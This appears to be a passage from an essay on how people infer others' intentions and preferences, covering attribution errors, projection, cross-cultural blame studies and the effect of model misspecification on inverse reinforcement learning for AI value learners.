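Jones and Harris considered whether their readers might have been reasoning sensibly. A writer who hated the task could have refused it, and even an obedient writer had to find the arguments and put them together. A fluent defence of Castro might therefore be weak evidence of sympathy for him. Jones and Harris expected the effect to disappear if the writer only read out a prepared speech. But this reasoning can justify only a small change in the reader's estimate unless a large share of Castro's opponents would refuse the task or do it badly. If one opponent in ten would, the probability that the writer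 sympathises with Castro rises from 0.20 to 0.22. In the debate experiment, readers of the prescribed pro-Castro speech rated the writer's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. In the segregation experiment, the speakers also had a list of ready-made arguments to draw on.

Another result is harder to explain as sensible reasoning. Some readers in the debate experiment saw a speech that gave both sides, although the debater had been told to argue for one. A debater who has to defend Castro and manages only half a defence probably dislikes him, while one who attacks Castro on instruction may just be doing as he is told. Yet readers rated the half-hearted defender at 33 and the obedient critic at about 24, so they thought the obedient critic was more opposed to Castro. Only seven people rated the half-hearted defender, so this result is suggestive rather than firm.

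Nobody could check these ratings against the truth, because Jones and Harris had made up the writers. The case for calling the ratings errors depends on the argument about likelihoods.

### Starting from one's own view

When the essay and the instructions gave conflicting cues about the writer's attitude, some readers seem to have relied on their own opinion of Castro. Among the seven who read a prescribed pro-Castro speech without first writing one, readers' own attitudes correlated at 0.93 with those they attributed to the writer. The groups were tiny, but later research on egocentric projection, the tendency to assume that others see things as we do, suggests a reason for this pattern.

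*Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) proposes that people guess another person's view by starting from their own and moving away from it in small steps, stopping at the first guess that seems plausible. Since many guesses may be plausible, they tend to stop too close to their own view.

In one of their experiments, 61 students in Vancouver tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which. They then estimated how many people could tell the drinks apart without being told. In an earlier blind test, 50 per cent had succeeded, no better than guessing. The 30 students offered no reward estimated 65 per cent on average. The other 31, who were offered a $50 gift certificate for the most accurate estimate, averaged 54 per cent.

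Time pressure can increase egocentric bias, the tendency to assume that others know what we know. Epley and colleagues played ambiguous phone messages to 96 students who already knew whether the caller was being sincere or sarcastic, and asked them to predict how a listener without this knowledge would take each message. When the caller was being sarcastic, students with three seconds to answer expected the listener to notice the sarcasm 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for students with no time limit. The students with no time limit showed no significant egocentric bias.

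In Bayesian terms, projection puts too much prior probability near the observer's own view, and stopping early leaves more distant hypotheses unexamined. A machine has no cola preference of its own to project, but it could start from the preferences of the people it learned from. A scheduling program that learned from a team of night owls might assume that everyone likes late meetings, then correct too little when a new colleague asked for an earlier one.

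However, projection is often a sensible starting point. Someone who has no idea how common a taste is, but has it themselves, should expect about two thirds of other people to share it. This follows from Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a proportion from a few cases. Projection was less justified for the students in the cola experiment, because tasting a drink with a known label is poor evidence of how it tastes to people who don't know the label.

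People can also misjudge someone else's feelings because they misjudge how they would feel in the same situation. Van Boven et al. describe people as first estimating how they would react themselves, then adjusting for differences between themselves and the other person. An observer who has just eaten may misjudge how hungry he would be after a day without food, and his guess about someone else's hunger would then start from that error.

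### Forgetting what others don't know

The curse of knowledge is the corresponding error about beliefs. People find it hard to ignore what they know when judging what someone else thinks. *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007) tested adults on a puzzle similar to those used with young children. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. The adults had to judge where Vicki would look first.

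In one experiment, participants estimated where a girl would look for her violin, which had been moved without her knowledge. She should look in the blue container, where she left it. Participants who knew that the violin was now in the red container gave a 34 per cent chance that she would look in the red container, compared with 23 per cent among participants who knew only that it had moved. Each group had about 50 people.

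In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the test in seven experiments with 3,074 people. The average effect was 0.20 standard deviations, less than half the original 0.47. They call this a failure to replicate because the original experiment had only about a 17 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small. The pooled results still suggest a real difference, but knowledge may not be the cause. In one of the experiments, participants also gave the red container higher ratings when the sister only rearranged the containers and the story never mentioned her touching the violin.

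In the formula, the curse of knowledge distorts the observer's prior over what the other person believes, and therefore the inference about what they want. Suppose Omar takes the bus to work although a faster train began running last week. Four in five commuters would prefer the train, but only half have heard of it. Commuters who don't know about the train take the bus, and the rest choose their preferred option 88 per cent of the time. An observer who calculates correctly puts the probability that Omar prefers the bus at 0.30. That estimate rises to 0.33 if the observer overestimates the chance that Omar has heard of the train by ten percentage points, and to 0.65 if the observer assumes he has heard of it.

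Like most IRL algorithms, the last observer assumes that the person being observed understands the situation. A value learner with a curse of knowledge as strong as a human's would slightly overestimate how much Omar likes buses, but would still do far better than those algorithms.

People may make larger errors in conversation. Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, argue that adults can reason about what others know but don't reliably do so when interpreting what others do. Their evidence comes from a game in which a "director" tells a participant to move objects. Epley and colleagues describe an earlier version in which the participant could see some objects that were hidden from the director. When an instruction seemed to fit one of these hidden objects, most participants looked at it first, and some reached for it. A kitchen robot that made the same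 error might hear "pass me the small cup", fetch a smaller one that its owner couldn't see, and wrongly infer that the owner prefers tiny cups.

Some critics attribute the errors in the game to the director's instructions. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* compares scripted directors with directors who spoke freely, and concludes that the scripted instructions were uncooperative. People normally expect a speaker to give enough detail to identify the right object. If the scripted instructions violate that expectation, a listener who picks the object that best fits the words is still using a good theory of how people talk. Rubio-Fernández (2017) also disputes that the game is a reliable test of theory of mind in communication, and Rubio-Fernández and Jara-Ettinger argue that its artificial demands limit how well participants can take the director's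 perspective. If these critics are right, a machine that learned to avoid the supposed error might understand ordinary speakers less well.

### Imagining and asking

The usual advice for avoiding egocentric mistakes is to put yourself in the other person's shoes. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, described several tests of understanding others to 336 people, and about two thirds predicted that this advice would improve accuracy. The researchers then ran 25 experiments in which participants, some of whom received the advice, tried to recognise emotions from faces, distinguish real smiles from fake ones, detect lies, and predict what strangers or romantic partners liked. Overall, those who tried to take the other person's perspective did slightly worse than the control groups, by about 0.23 standard deviations.

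The experiments show that deliberately trying to imagine another person's mind adds nothing reliable to the theory of mind people use naturally. The control groups were using theory of mind too, so the results don't mean it is useless.

In the last experiment, one partner in each of 104 couples predicted on a seven-point scale how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

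| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought they had right | Correlation with partner's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 | 0.50 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 | 0.39 |
| Asked about every statement | 8.6 | 14.8 | 0.81 |

The couples had been together for ten years on average, but people who didn't ask their partners got only slightly more answers exactly right than the three or so expected from random guessing. Further groups asked their partners about half of the statements and improved only on the ones they had discussed.

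Asking people what they think gives the observer new evidence, which is strong if people usually mean what they say. Imagining their perspective only rearranges what the observer already believes. Participants who imagined another person's perspective relied somewhat less on their own views in several of the tests, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. A value learner that copied this approach might write a convincing account of its owner's day, then misjudge more of her opinions with at least as much confidence.

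The comparison gives asking an advantage, since the correct answers were the partners' own ratings, made shortly after the conversation. It shows that asking is a good way to learn what someone will say. The researchers acknowledge that people can be unreliable when they explain their own mental processes. Still, *Through a looking glass, darkly*, a review of research on how people judge other minds, also recommends getting someone's perspective directly, as the most widely effective way to improve accuracy.

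People do predict the opinions of those close to them better than those of strangers. In another experiment, participants used any strategy they liked to predict the opinions of a romantic partner and of a stranger they had just met. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the partner's answers and 0.07 with the stranger's. Some of this advantage may come from partners being similar rather than knowing each other well. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Hoch in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had assumed complete agreement.

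Closeness can also make people careless. In *Closeness-communication bias*, Carter, Epley and colleagues found that participants following a friend's directions were more likely to reach for an object only the participants themselves could see than those following a stranger's. The researchers suggest that people monitor a stranger's perspective because they know they must, but relax with a friend. Knowing someone for a long time seems to give people a better prior about that person's tastes, but doesn't ensure that they check what the person currently knows.

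### People who differ from the observer

If people understand others partly by using their own minds as a guide, they should be worse at understanding people unlike them. The sociologist Damian Milton described misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people as a "double empathy problem", in which two people with very different dispositions both struggle to understand each other. Psychologists have traditionally attributed these misunderstandings to a deficit in the autistic person. *The social self*, a review of research on communication between pairs of people, describes an experiment in which autistic people passed information to one another about as well as non-autistic people did, while mixed pairs did worse and felt less rapport.

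The finding about rapport has held up better than the one about information. Crompton and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, ran a larger study in which 311 people passed information along chains. The University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* (2025) reports that autistic and non-autistic people communicated differently but equally successfully. Edinburgh Neuroscience's summary (2025) reports lower rapport in mixed pairs but no loss of information, and better rapport when people knew whether their partner was autistic.

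*Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024) tested understanding more directly by showing members of the general population videos of autistic and non-autistic people describing emotional events. Viewers were less accurate at following how strongly the autistic speakers had felt, especially when the emotion was happiness or sadness. This supports half of Milton's claim, but autistic speakers' emotions might be harder for anyone to follow, and only a comparison with autistic viewers could rule that out. *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions* (Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson, 2023) surveyed autistic and non-autistic people and found that each group believed it was better at reading its own members, though such beliefs are weak evidence of actual skill.

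The error here seems to be in the likelihood, because the same behaviour can mean different things in different people. According to *Communication in Autistic Adults*, a review of the research, more eye contact and small signals of listening go with higher rapport between non-autistic people, but less of both goes with higher rapport between autistic people. An observer who applies the non-autistic pattern to everyone will take an autistic man's averted gaze as evidence that he dislikes a visitor, even when he is enjoying the visitor's company. Further observation would only strengthen the mistake. The set of hypotheses can also be too narrow, for example if the observer never considers that the man left a party because the lights were painful.

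People observing a conversation may also be biased. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023) had 102 non-autistic students rate recorded conversations. The students tended to rate non-autistic people and their conversations most favourably. A value learner trained on such ratings could classify a conversation as unsuccessful because the speakers' manner was unfamiliar to the raters.

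In *The double empathy problem*, Livingston and colleagues (2024) call the theory poorly conceptualised and argue that researchers confuse it with many other ideas. In The Conversation's *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?*, they add that studies have concentrated on autism and neglected other differences between people, such as gender. *In defense of the double empathy problem hypothesis* replies to this critique. A value learner can use the narrower finding about eye contact even if it is unclear whether similarity improves understanding in general.

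### Leaving the errors out

A machine could keep the structure of human inference and drop some of these errors quite easily. The food-truck model already avoids the curse of knowledge, because it assumes the walker knows only what he could have learned from what he has seen. A machine could also treat an assigned essay as a choice with only one option, which gives no evidence of the writer's preferences. Jern and colleagues found that people reason well about the options someone passed up when those options are bags of sweets, so their trouble with essays seems to lie in applying the method rather than in the method itself. Errors that shrink when people have more time or a reason to try harder are also good candidates for removal, since a program can examine distant hypotheses as thoroughly as near ones.

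Projection is harder to remove, because it supplies information. A person who knows nothing about a stranger still knows their own mind, which is often a fair guide to the stranger's. A machine that dropped projection and assumed even odds about every taste would do worse. To replace projection, it would need evidence of what many kinds of people want, from surveys or from asking them. Correcting the mistake about averted gaze, for instance, requires autistic people's own reports of when they were enjoying themselves.

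The errors could also return through the training data. If programmers scored a program against the judgements of readers like those at Duke, they would mark it down for correctly rating both writers of assigned essays the same. The people being observed are a better source of labels than onlookers, at least for opinions they can report.

But an AI assistant has to interpret their reports as carefully as the essays. A call-centre worker who tells the assistant that she loves the insurance policy may mean it, or she may be saying so because her manager is listening. To interpret her answer, the assistant has to estimate how likely she would be to give it if she disliked the policy. Jones and Harris's readers got that kind of estimate wrong.

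## Studies of how cultures explain behaviour differently

The readers who misjudged the assigned essays were students at Duke, and many participants in the other experiments were also North American. Their way of explaining behaviour might be universal or specific to their culture. If it is specific to their culture, a value learner that copied it would misread people from other cultures.

The claim that theory of mind varies between cultures may mean that people in some cultures are less able to work out what others want, that some societies discourage talk about other people's minds, or that some give intentions less weight when they judge an act. There is good evidence for the last two differences, but very little for a difference in ability.

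### Personality or circumstances

In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller compared people in Chicago with people in Mysore, in southern India. According to the Goethe-Institut's *The Fundamental Error of Lee Ross*, she asked them to recall misconduct they had witnessed and explain why the person did it. One Indian participant had paid a worker in advance, and the worker disappeared without doing the job. The participant blamed the worker's poverty. An American whose colleague had taken credit for his ideas blamed the colleague's selfishness.

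Americans referred to the wrongdoer's personality in 45 per cent of their explanations and to the context in 15 per cent. Indians referred to personality in 15 per cent and to context in 32 per cent. American children aged 8 to 11 mentioned personality in 13 per cent of their explanations, and American 15-year-olds in 30 per cent. According to the textbook publisher Lumen Learning, 8- and 11-year-olds in the two countries did not differ, but 15-year-olds and adults did. People seem to learn this part of their theory of mind fairly late, from those around them.

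Participants chose their own incidents, so Americans may have remembered more selfish colleagues and Indians more desperate workers. Morris and Peng (1994), in *Culture and Cause*, avoided this problem by comparing newspaper reports of the same crimes. English-language papers tended to explain the crimes by the criminal's character, while Chinese-language papers put more weight on the situation. American and Chinese students also differed in how they explained social events but not physical ones, so the difference seems specific to explanations of people's behaviour.

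Even so, the difference between cultures is one of degree. Carleton College's *Choi & Nisbett (1998)* gives figures for a version of the essay experiment with 202 students in Michigan and 159 in Seoul, using essays on the death penalty. On a scale from 10 to 70, the Americans rated writers assigned to defend the death penalty as 37 points more favourable to it than writers assigned to oppose it. The Koreans' gap was 29 points. Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan (1999) conclude from a review of such studies that people in most cultures think in terms of personality, and that East Asians differ mainly in believing more strongly in the power of situations. This helps them avoid the error when the constraint on someone's behaviour is obvious. A programmer who replaced American assumptions with Korean ones would therefore remove only part of the error.

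Explaining an act by its circumstances is also different from excusing it. In *Not That Important Why You Did It*, Park, Vepachedu and colleagues (2025) point out that cross-cultural studies contradict the prediction that people in interdependent cultures punish offenders less because they blame the situation more. They argue that the cause of an act matters less to interdependent people when they assign blame. A machine therefore could not reliably predict how forgiving people are from how they explain a crime.

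### Accidents, thefts and poisoned wells

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, measured blame directly by presenting short stories to 322 people in ten societies: Los Angeles, the rural Western community of Storozhnitsa, and eight small-scale societies that included hunter-gatherers, herders and gardeners.

Each participant heard four stories, in which someone struck another person, poisoned a village well, took someone's bag or broke a food taboo. In one story the act was deliberate, and in another it was accidental, as when a man takes a bag that he thinks is his own. The other two stories didn't state the person's intention but gave a reason for the person to do the act, such as valuables in the bag, or a reason not to. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how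 it would affect the person's reputation.

Overall, the odds of a judgement one step more severe were 5 times as high when the person had a bad intention or motive. They were 20 times as high for theft, 7 times for poisoning and only 1.5 times for the food taboo. But intentions had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. In the theft and poisoning stories, intentions mattered a lot in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but little or not at all to the Himba, the Yasawans and the Hadza. People in these three societies judged someone who poisoned a well by accident about as harshly as someone who did it on purpose.

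A second set of stories tested excuses for hitting someone. Self-defence and needing to reach a bucket to put out a fire counted as good excuses in every society. Insanity counted for a lot in Los Angeles and for nothing on Yasawa. The same was true of an honest mistake, in which a man thinks he is breaking up a fight but the fighters are only playing. No society excused a man who sincerely believed that hitting the weak toughens them up.

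Barrett and colleagues conclude that people everywhere take reasons into account in some way, but that the same reasons count differently in different societies. Their samples were small, averaging 32 people per society, so a non-significant result in one society is weak evidence that people there ignore intentions. The International Cognition and Culture Institute's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* adds that Barrett and colleagues' conclusion is close to common sense, because people everywhere could take intentions into account but do so in different ways.

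The weight of intentions also varies within a society. Californians, for example, fine drivers for speeding whether or not they meant to. A recent review, *Mental states* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people give mental states more or less weight depending on the advantages and disadvantages of doing so in the situation. It also describes backward inference, in which a bad outcome leads people to think worse of the state of mind behind it.

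### The opacity of other minds

The result from Yasawa did not surprise anthropologists, because ethnographers had long reported that people in parts of the Pacific decline to say what others are thinking. Robbins and Rumsey (2008) introduced a collection of such work in the journal *Anthropological Quarterly*. Anthropologists usually call the doctrine opacity of mind. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology gives it in two forms, that one cannot know another person's mind and that one should not presume to. People who hold only the second form might still guess what others are thinking.

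McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, report that Yasawan villagers in Fiji regard a person's thoughts as private and an improper subject for conversation. The villagers probably still think about one another's intentions, because they believe that sorcery can cause illness and death. This belief suggests that they see hidden human intentions behind events that Californians would attribute to bad luck.

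McNamara and colleagues compared 151 Yasawans with 219 Indo-Fijians and 561 North Americans to find out how the doctrine affects moral judgement. Like Yasawans, Indo-Fijians, who are descended from Indian labourers, live in close, family-centred communities, but they have no rule against discussing other people's minds. The crucial comparison was between accidents, where a harmless intention leads to a bad outcome, and failed attempts, where a bad intention leads to no harm. Ratings ran from −2 to +2.

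| Participants | How bad a failed attempt was, compared with an accident | How much punishment it deserved |
|---|---|---|
| Yasawans | 0.20 points less bad | 0.15 points less |
| Indo-Fijians | 0.85 points worse | 0.55 points more |
| North Americans | 0.50 points worse | 0.46 points more |

Only the Yasawans thought the accident was worse, and even they judged deliberate harm most severely. The Indo-Fijian results count against the explanation that collectivist societies care less about intentions. They also seem inconsistent with Miller's results from Mysore, although the Indo-Fijian population has spent a century in Fiji. Taken at face value, the two sets of results suggest that people can put great weight on intentions when judging an act even if people living near their relatives in India tend to explain acts by circumstances.

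In a second study, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students answered questions about God before judging each story. The questions were about either the thoughts or the actions God would want from them. Yasawans also answered some about ancestor spirits. After the questions about thoughts, Yasawans rated failed attempts nearly a point more deserving of punishment than after the questions about actions, and they now judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents. The Canadians' judgements did not change significantly.

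McNamara and colleagues take this to mean that Yasawans can use intentions as readily as anyone but do not normally have them in mind. Morris similarly explains differences between Americans and Chinese by saying that an idea of agency comes to mind more easily the more prominent it is in a society's public life. However, the questions also asked whether God could punish people for their thoughts, which may have reminded Yasawans of a religious rule against bad thoughts rather than just reminding them that thoughts exist. The comparisons also rely on only a few dozen Yasawan judgements for each combination of story and question.

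### Ability, manners and moral weight

Neither Barrett and colleagues nor McNamara and colleagues tested whether people can infer a goal from behaviour. Their stories usually stated what the person intended or gave strong hints, so participants didn't have to work it out from behaviour alone, as the food-truck participants did. The limited evidence suggests that this ability is intact. Yasawans correctly rated failed attempts as more intentional than accidents, although they were less willing than the other groups to call an accident unintentional, and rated it about halfway between "on purpose" and "by accident".

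Researchers also disagree about whether all humans are born with the ability. Nisbett and Norenzayan mostly emphasise how much cultures differ in *Culture and Cognition* (2002), but they think babies are born prepared to develop a theory of mind because it appears so early in life. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues instead that people learn to read minds much as they learn to read print, from more experienced members of their community, and that evolution supplied only more general abilities.

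Studies of children give her some support. According to McNamara and colleagues, children in traditional communities often pass false-belief tests (puzzles like the one about Vicki's violin) later, especially where people consider minds opaque. Children who know more words for mental states pass earlier. But a child who has learned that it is rude to speculate about other people's thoughts may simply be slow to answer when an adult asks what Vicki thinks.

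Lillard (1997), in *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior*, questions whether the supposedly inborn concepts are the same everywhere. The Ilongot of the Philippines have no word that matches "mind". Their nearest equivalent, *rinawa*, thinks and feels, but plants also have it, it wanders off during dreams, and old people have little left. Lillard suggests that children are open to many different explanations and keep those their culture repeats.

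Her list of possible explanations is useful for programmers. A woman who jiggles her leg may be a nervous person, think it will help her lose weight, or be about to give a speech. Her mother-in-law may be criticising her. The cause may also be a spirit, three cups of coffee, or the planets. Inverse planning handles the weight-loss explanation well, and can represent the speech and the mother-in-law with some effort. People in different societies would give these explanations very different priors.

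The two sides' views partly overlap. Someone who thinks babies are born with a simple expectation that people pursue goals can also accept that babies learn from adults which goals to expect. It would then be reasonable to copy the structure of inverse planning everywhere and relearn the priors in each culture. If Heyes is entirely right, the whole template is teachable, and a machine could in principle learn it from the same conversations and stories that children do, though it would learn whichever version they contained.

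The variation in blame is less troublesome for value learning than Miller's results, because it can reflect differences in values. A Yasawan who condemns an accidental poisoning may understand that the poisoner meant no harm. Her judgement shows that she cares about the damage to the village. A value learner should record that as one of her values, but it need not change how the machine infers anyone's goals. Miller's results do bear on how it infers goals, because the tendency to see personality or circumstances behind an act is part of the method of inference.

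### One appointment, two explanations

Joseph manages a small office and gives a job to his cousin instead of a better-qualified stranger. One observer thinks that Joseph is an opportunist who bends the rules when he stands to gain, and that the cousin will owe him a favour. Another thinks Joseph is doing what a man in his position owes his family.

Suppose that passing over the better candidate costs Joseph 1 point of utility. The first observer infers a reward function in which a favour or a bribe is worth 3 and family duty nothing. In the second observer's version, helping a relative is worth 3 and personal gain nothing. In both, hiring the cousin is worth 2 points more than not hiring him, so with a β of 1 Joseph does it with probability 0.88. The appointment is therefore no evidence at all for either reading. The predictions come apart only with the next weak candidate:

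| Weak candidate | Chance of getting the job if Joseph is an opportunist | Chance if he is meeting an obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Cousin who can return the favour | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Stranger who offers a bribe | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Poor relative who can never repay him | 0.27 | 0.88 |

An assistant that accepted the first reading would look for profitable favours on Joseph's behalf and turn away his poorest relatives, both of which he might find insulting.

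### Whose assumptions to copy

A programmer could use one template for everyone, which would be easy to inspect and correct. The near-universal excuses of self-defence and necessity suggest that people share a core on which to base it. But the programmer would probably take the template from the people who are easiest to study. The two Western societies among the ten that Barrett and colleagues visited showed the largest effects of intentions and excuses, so a template based on them would treat an extreme as typical of humans. A machine that learned from text would have a similar bias, even if nobody chose it. If English-language newspapers still explain crimes by character more than Chinese-language ones do, a program trained mostly on English would be more likely to take Joseph for an opportunist.

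Giving each community its own template would be fairer to people who explain themselves in local terms, but someone would have to draw the boundaries, which is hard. In Fiji, Yasawans and Indo-Fijians live under the same government and both organise their lives around family, but they reach opposite verdicts on accidents. Children in Chicago would need a different template at 8 and at 15. Many of Joseph's relatives may live in a village and his employers in a city, and he may see his own decision differently depending on which of them he has just spoken to. A machine that assigned him a template by nationality before learning anything else about him would be stereotyping him.

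It seems better for the machine to treat the templates as hypotheses and test them against Joseph's behaviour. Miller's percentages can provide rough starting probabilities. Of the explanations that mentioned either personality or context, 75 per cent of the American ones and 32 per cent of the Indian ones cited personality. Suppose one machine starts with a probability of 0.75 that Joseph is an opportunist and another with 0.32. If he then turns down two bribes, the probabilities fall to 0.07 and 0.01. The machines now agree for practical purposes because each gave the other's preferred explanation a meaningful probability from the start. A machine without family obligation among its hypotheses would have had to treat both refusals as random slips.

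This works for questions that Joseph's behaviour can answer. But a third observer might agree that he hired his cousin out of obligation, yet regard the obligation as family pressure that stops him doing what he really wants. On this view, a helpful assistant would give him a polite excuse for saying no. The second observer thinks that being a good cousin *is* what he wants, and would have the assistant look out for vacancies that suit his relatives. Both expect him to refuse bribes and hire relatives. It might help to see what he does when his family would never find out, but even if he then hired the stranger, someone could reasonably say that he values his family's good opinion. To settle the matter, the machine needs a normative assumption, and people from different societies may well make different ones. Averaging their templates would give it a compromise that perhaps nobody holds.

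Joseph is the obvious person to consult. His answer will also reflect the norms he grew up with, but he has a better claim than a programmer to decide which of them count. How to ask him is a separate question. On Yasawa, a machine could watch what people do and infer their goals without saying them aloud, as the villagers presumably do. But it could behave badly by announcing at dinner that an uncle was angry because he felt jealous, even if that were true.

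## Attempts to learn human biases from data

The main alternative to copying human theory of mind is to learn people's biases from data on how they actually choose. A machine would use records of many people's choices to learn a model of behaviour that includes their biases, then use that model to infer what a particular person wants from their choices. The appeal is that nobody has to list the biases in advance, whereas Evans and colleagues specified temptation themselves.

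The machine still needs some assumptions, because behaviour alone is consistent with every possible set of values. The practical questions are how few assumptions are enough and how much harm a slightly wrong model does.

### A planner learned from examples

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether she underestimated the work, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who attributes her behaviour to impatience might conclude that she enjoys working long nights. A machine that reached the same conclusion might harm her by creating more late-night work for her.

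They tested the idea on simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Moves sometimes failed and sent the person sideways. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly. Others were impatient in the naive or the sophisticated way, planned only a few steps ahead, or overestimated or underestimated the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version that chose moves by the softmax rule, making twelve types in all.

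The learned planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and predicted what the person would do. If the rewards were known, training adjusted the network until its predictions matched the person's behaviour. If the network was already trained, it stayed fixed and training adjusted only the rewards.

Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is a strong assumption, since people probably have special habits for particular tasks, but it doesn't rule out a person who fails at everything on purpose. They therefore tried two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the machine the person's rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. It learned a model of the person's planning from those tasks and used it to infer the rewards in the other 1,000. In the other version, they gave it no rewards but assumed that people are close to optimal.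 They first trained a network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together.

They scored each method by the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards. For comparison, they inferred rewards with networks trained only to imitate an optimal or a noisily rational agent, and with an exact planning calculation instead of a network.

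| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume noisy rationality | Learn biases, some rewards known | Learn biases, no rewards known | Exact calculation, no learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Naive and impatient | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Naive and impatient, with noise | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
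| Overconfident, with noise | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% | 9% |

Learning the biases scored about ten percentage points higher than assuming noisy rationality when the machine was given some of the rewards, and about seven points higher when it was given none. But a neural network only approximates planning, which lowers the score. For a person who planned perfectly, the exact calculation scored 98 per cent and the learned planners scored less than 90. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss is much larger than the gain from learning the biases.

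Their averages are more favourable to learning than that. The exact calculation did very well for people who made no random errors but very badly for most of those who did, so it averaged only 72 per cent. An exact planner that also properly accounted for noise might have beaten everything else in the table, but the experiment didn't include one.

The assumption that people are nearly optimal was essential. When the researchers skipped the stage in which the network imitates a perfect planner, the score fell from 86 per cent to 3 per cent. The method replaced a list of biases with a much shorter normative assumption, but somebody still had to supply it. A person must either tell the machine what the demonstrators wanted or vouch for their competence. The later methods of Schwarzer and colleagues and of Banerjee and colleagues also start from known rewards.

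### How a wrong model misleads

Steinhardt and Evans explained in a 2017 essay how inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can infer the wrong preferences when its model of a person doesn't match how that person chooses, a problem called misspecification. The model may be wrong about what the person can do, what they know, or what they are planning. For example, if the system assumes that someone walking to a closed café knew it was closed, it may infer that they wanted a walk, and it may interpret repeated password resets as a preference for resetting passwords when the person just keeps forgetting theirs.

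They also simulated a procrastinator who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last. As with the unwritten comments on a friend's paper, a program that assumed noisy rationality inferred within six days that the person didn't care, while one that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never inferred this with confidence. When the person did the task, the first program attributed the whole sequence to random noise, and its estimate of how much they cared returned to roughly its starting value.

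Long plans are a particular problem because a badly wrong explanation can predict nearly every action. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A program that models them as enjoying boring jobs is right 99 per cent of the time. A program that models the goal correctly but makes small mistakes about how the person pursues it could easily score lower, and a programmer who compared only the scores would keep the first program.

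A similar case shows how a small error in the assumed bias can reverse the inferred preference. Rosa has a free hour every evening. She practises the piano on 88 per cent of evenings and watches television on the rest. An evening's practice improves her playing about 100 days later, and the observer knows she would value this improvement at 10 if it came immediately. The observer wants to know whether she enjoys practising more than watching television.

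With the softmax rule and a β of 1, choosing practice 88 per cent of the time means that practice is worth about 2 more to her than television, all things considered. If *r* is how much more she enjoys the practice itself, and γ is the weight she gives to a reward one day away, then

$$r + 10\,\gamma^{100} = 2$$

Suppose γ is really 0.99, but the observer assumes 0.98.

| | Rosa as she is | Rosa as the observer sees her |
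|---|---|---|
| Weight on a reward one day away | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Weight on a reward 100 days away | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Value today of playing better later | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Enjoyment of practice compared with television | −1.7 | +0.7 |
| How often she would practise if it led nowhere | 16% | 66% |

Rosa dislikes practising and does it to play better, but the observer concludes that she likes it. Both accounts predict that she practises on 88 per cent of evenings, so watching her for another ten years would not correct the mistake. If an injury meant she could never improve, an assistant that accepted the observer's conclusion would keep reserving an hour a day for scales. Watching her when the benefit of practice is only a week away would help, because the two discount rates then have nearly the same effect.

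### Worst cases

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which errors in modelling a person's behaviour are harmless in general, assuming that the observer has unlimited data and that the person takes every available action at least occasionally. Under these conditions, a machine that assumes the softmax rule infers rewards that correctly identify the best course of action, as long as the person takes the best actions more often than any others in every situation. The exact pattern of the person's mistakes doesn't matter. A machine that assumes perfect rationality has no such guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way.

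This is somewhat reassuring for programmers who assume noisy rationality, but someone who usually gives in to temptation doesn't meet the condition. Meeting it also guarantees only that the model identifies the best plan correctly. To rank all possible plans correctly, which matters when the best one isn't available, the softmax model can be wrong only about β.

An observer can also be wrong about how much a person discounts the future or how likely an action is to lead to each outcome. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the resulting error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all plans identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated reward functions usually score about 0.5. Any error in the discount rate or the outcome probabilities, however small, makes it impossible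 to guarantee a score below 0.5. The proofs cover the three standard models of behavior in IRL, including the perfectly rational and softmax models.

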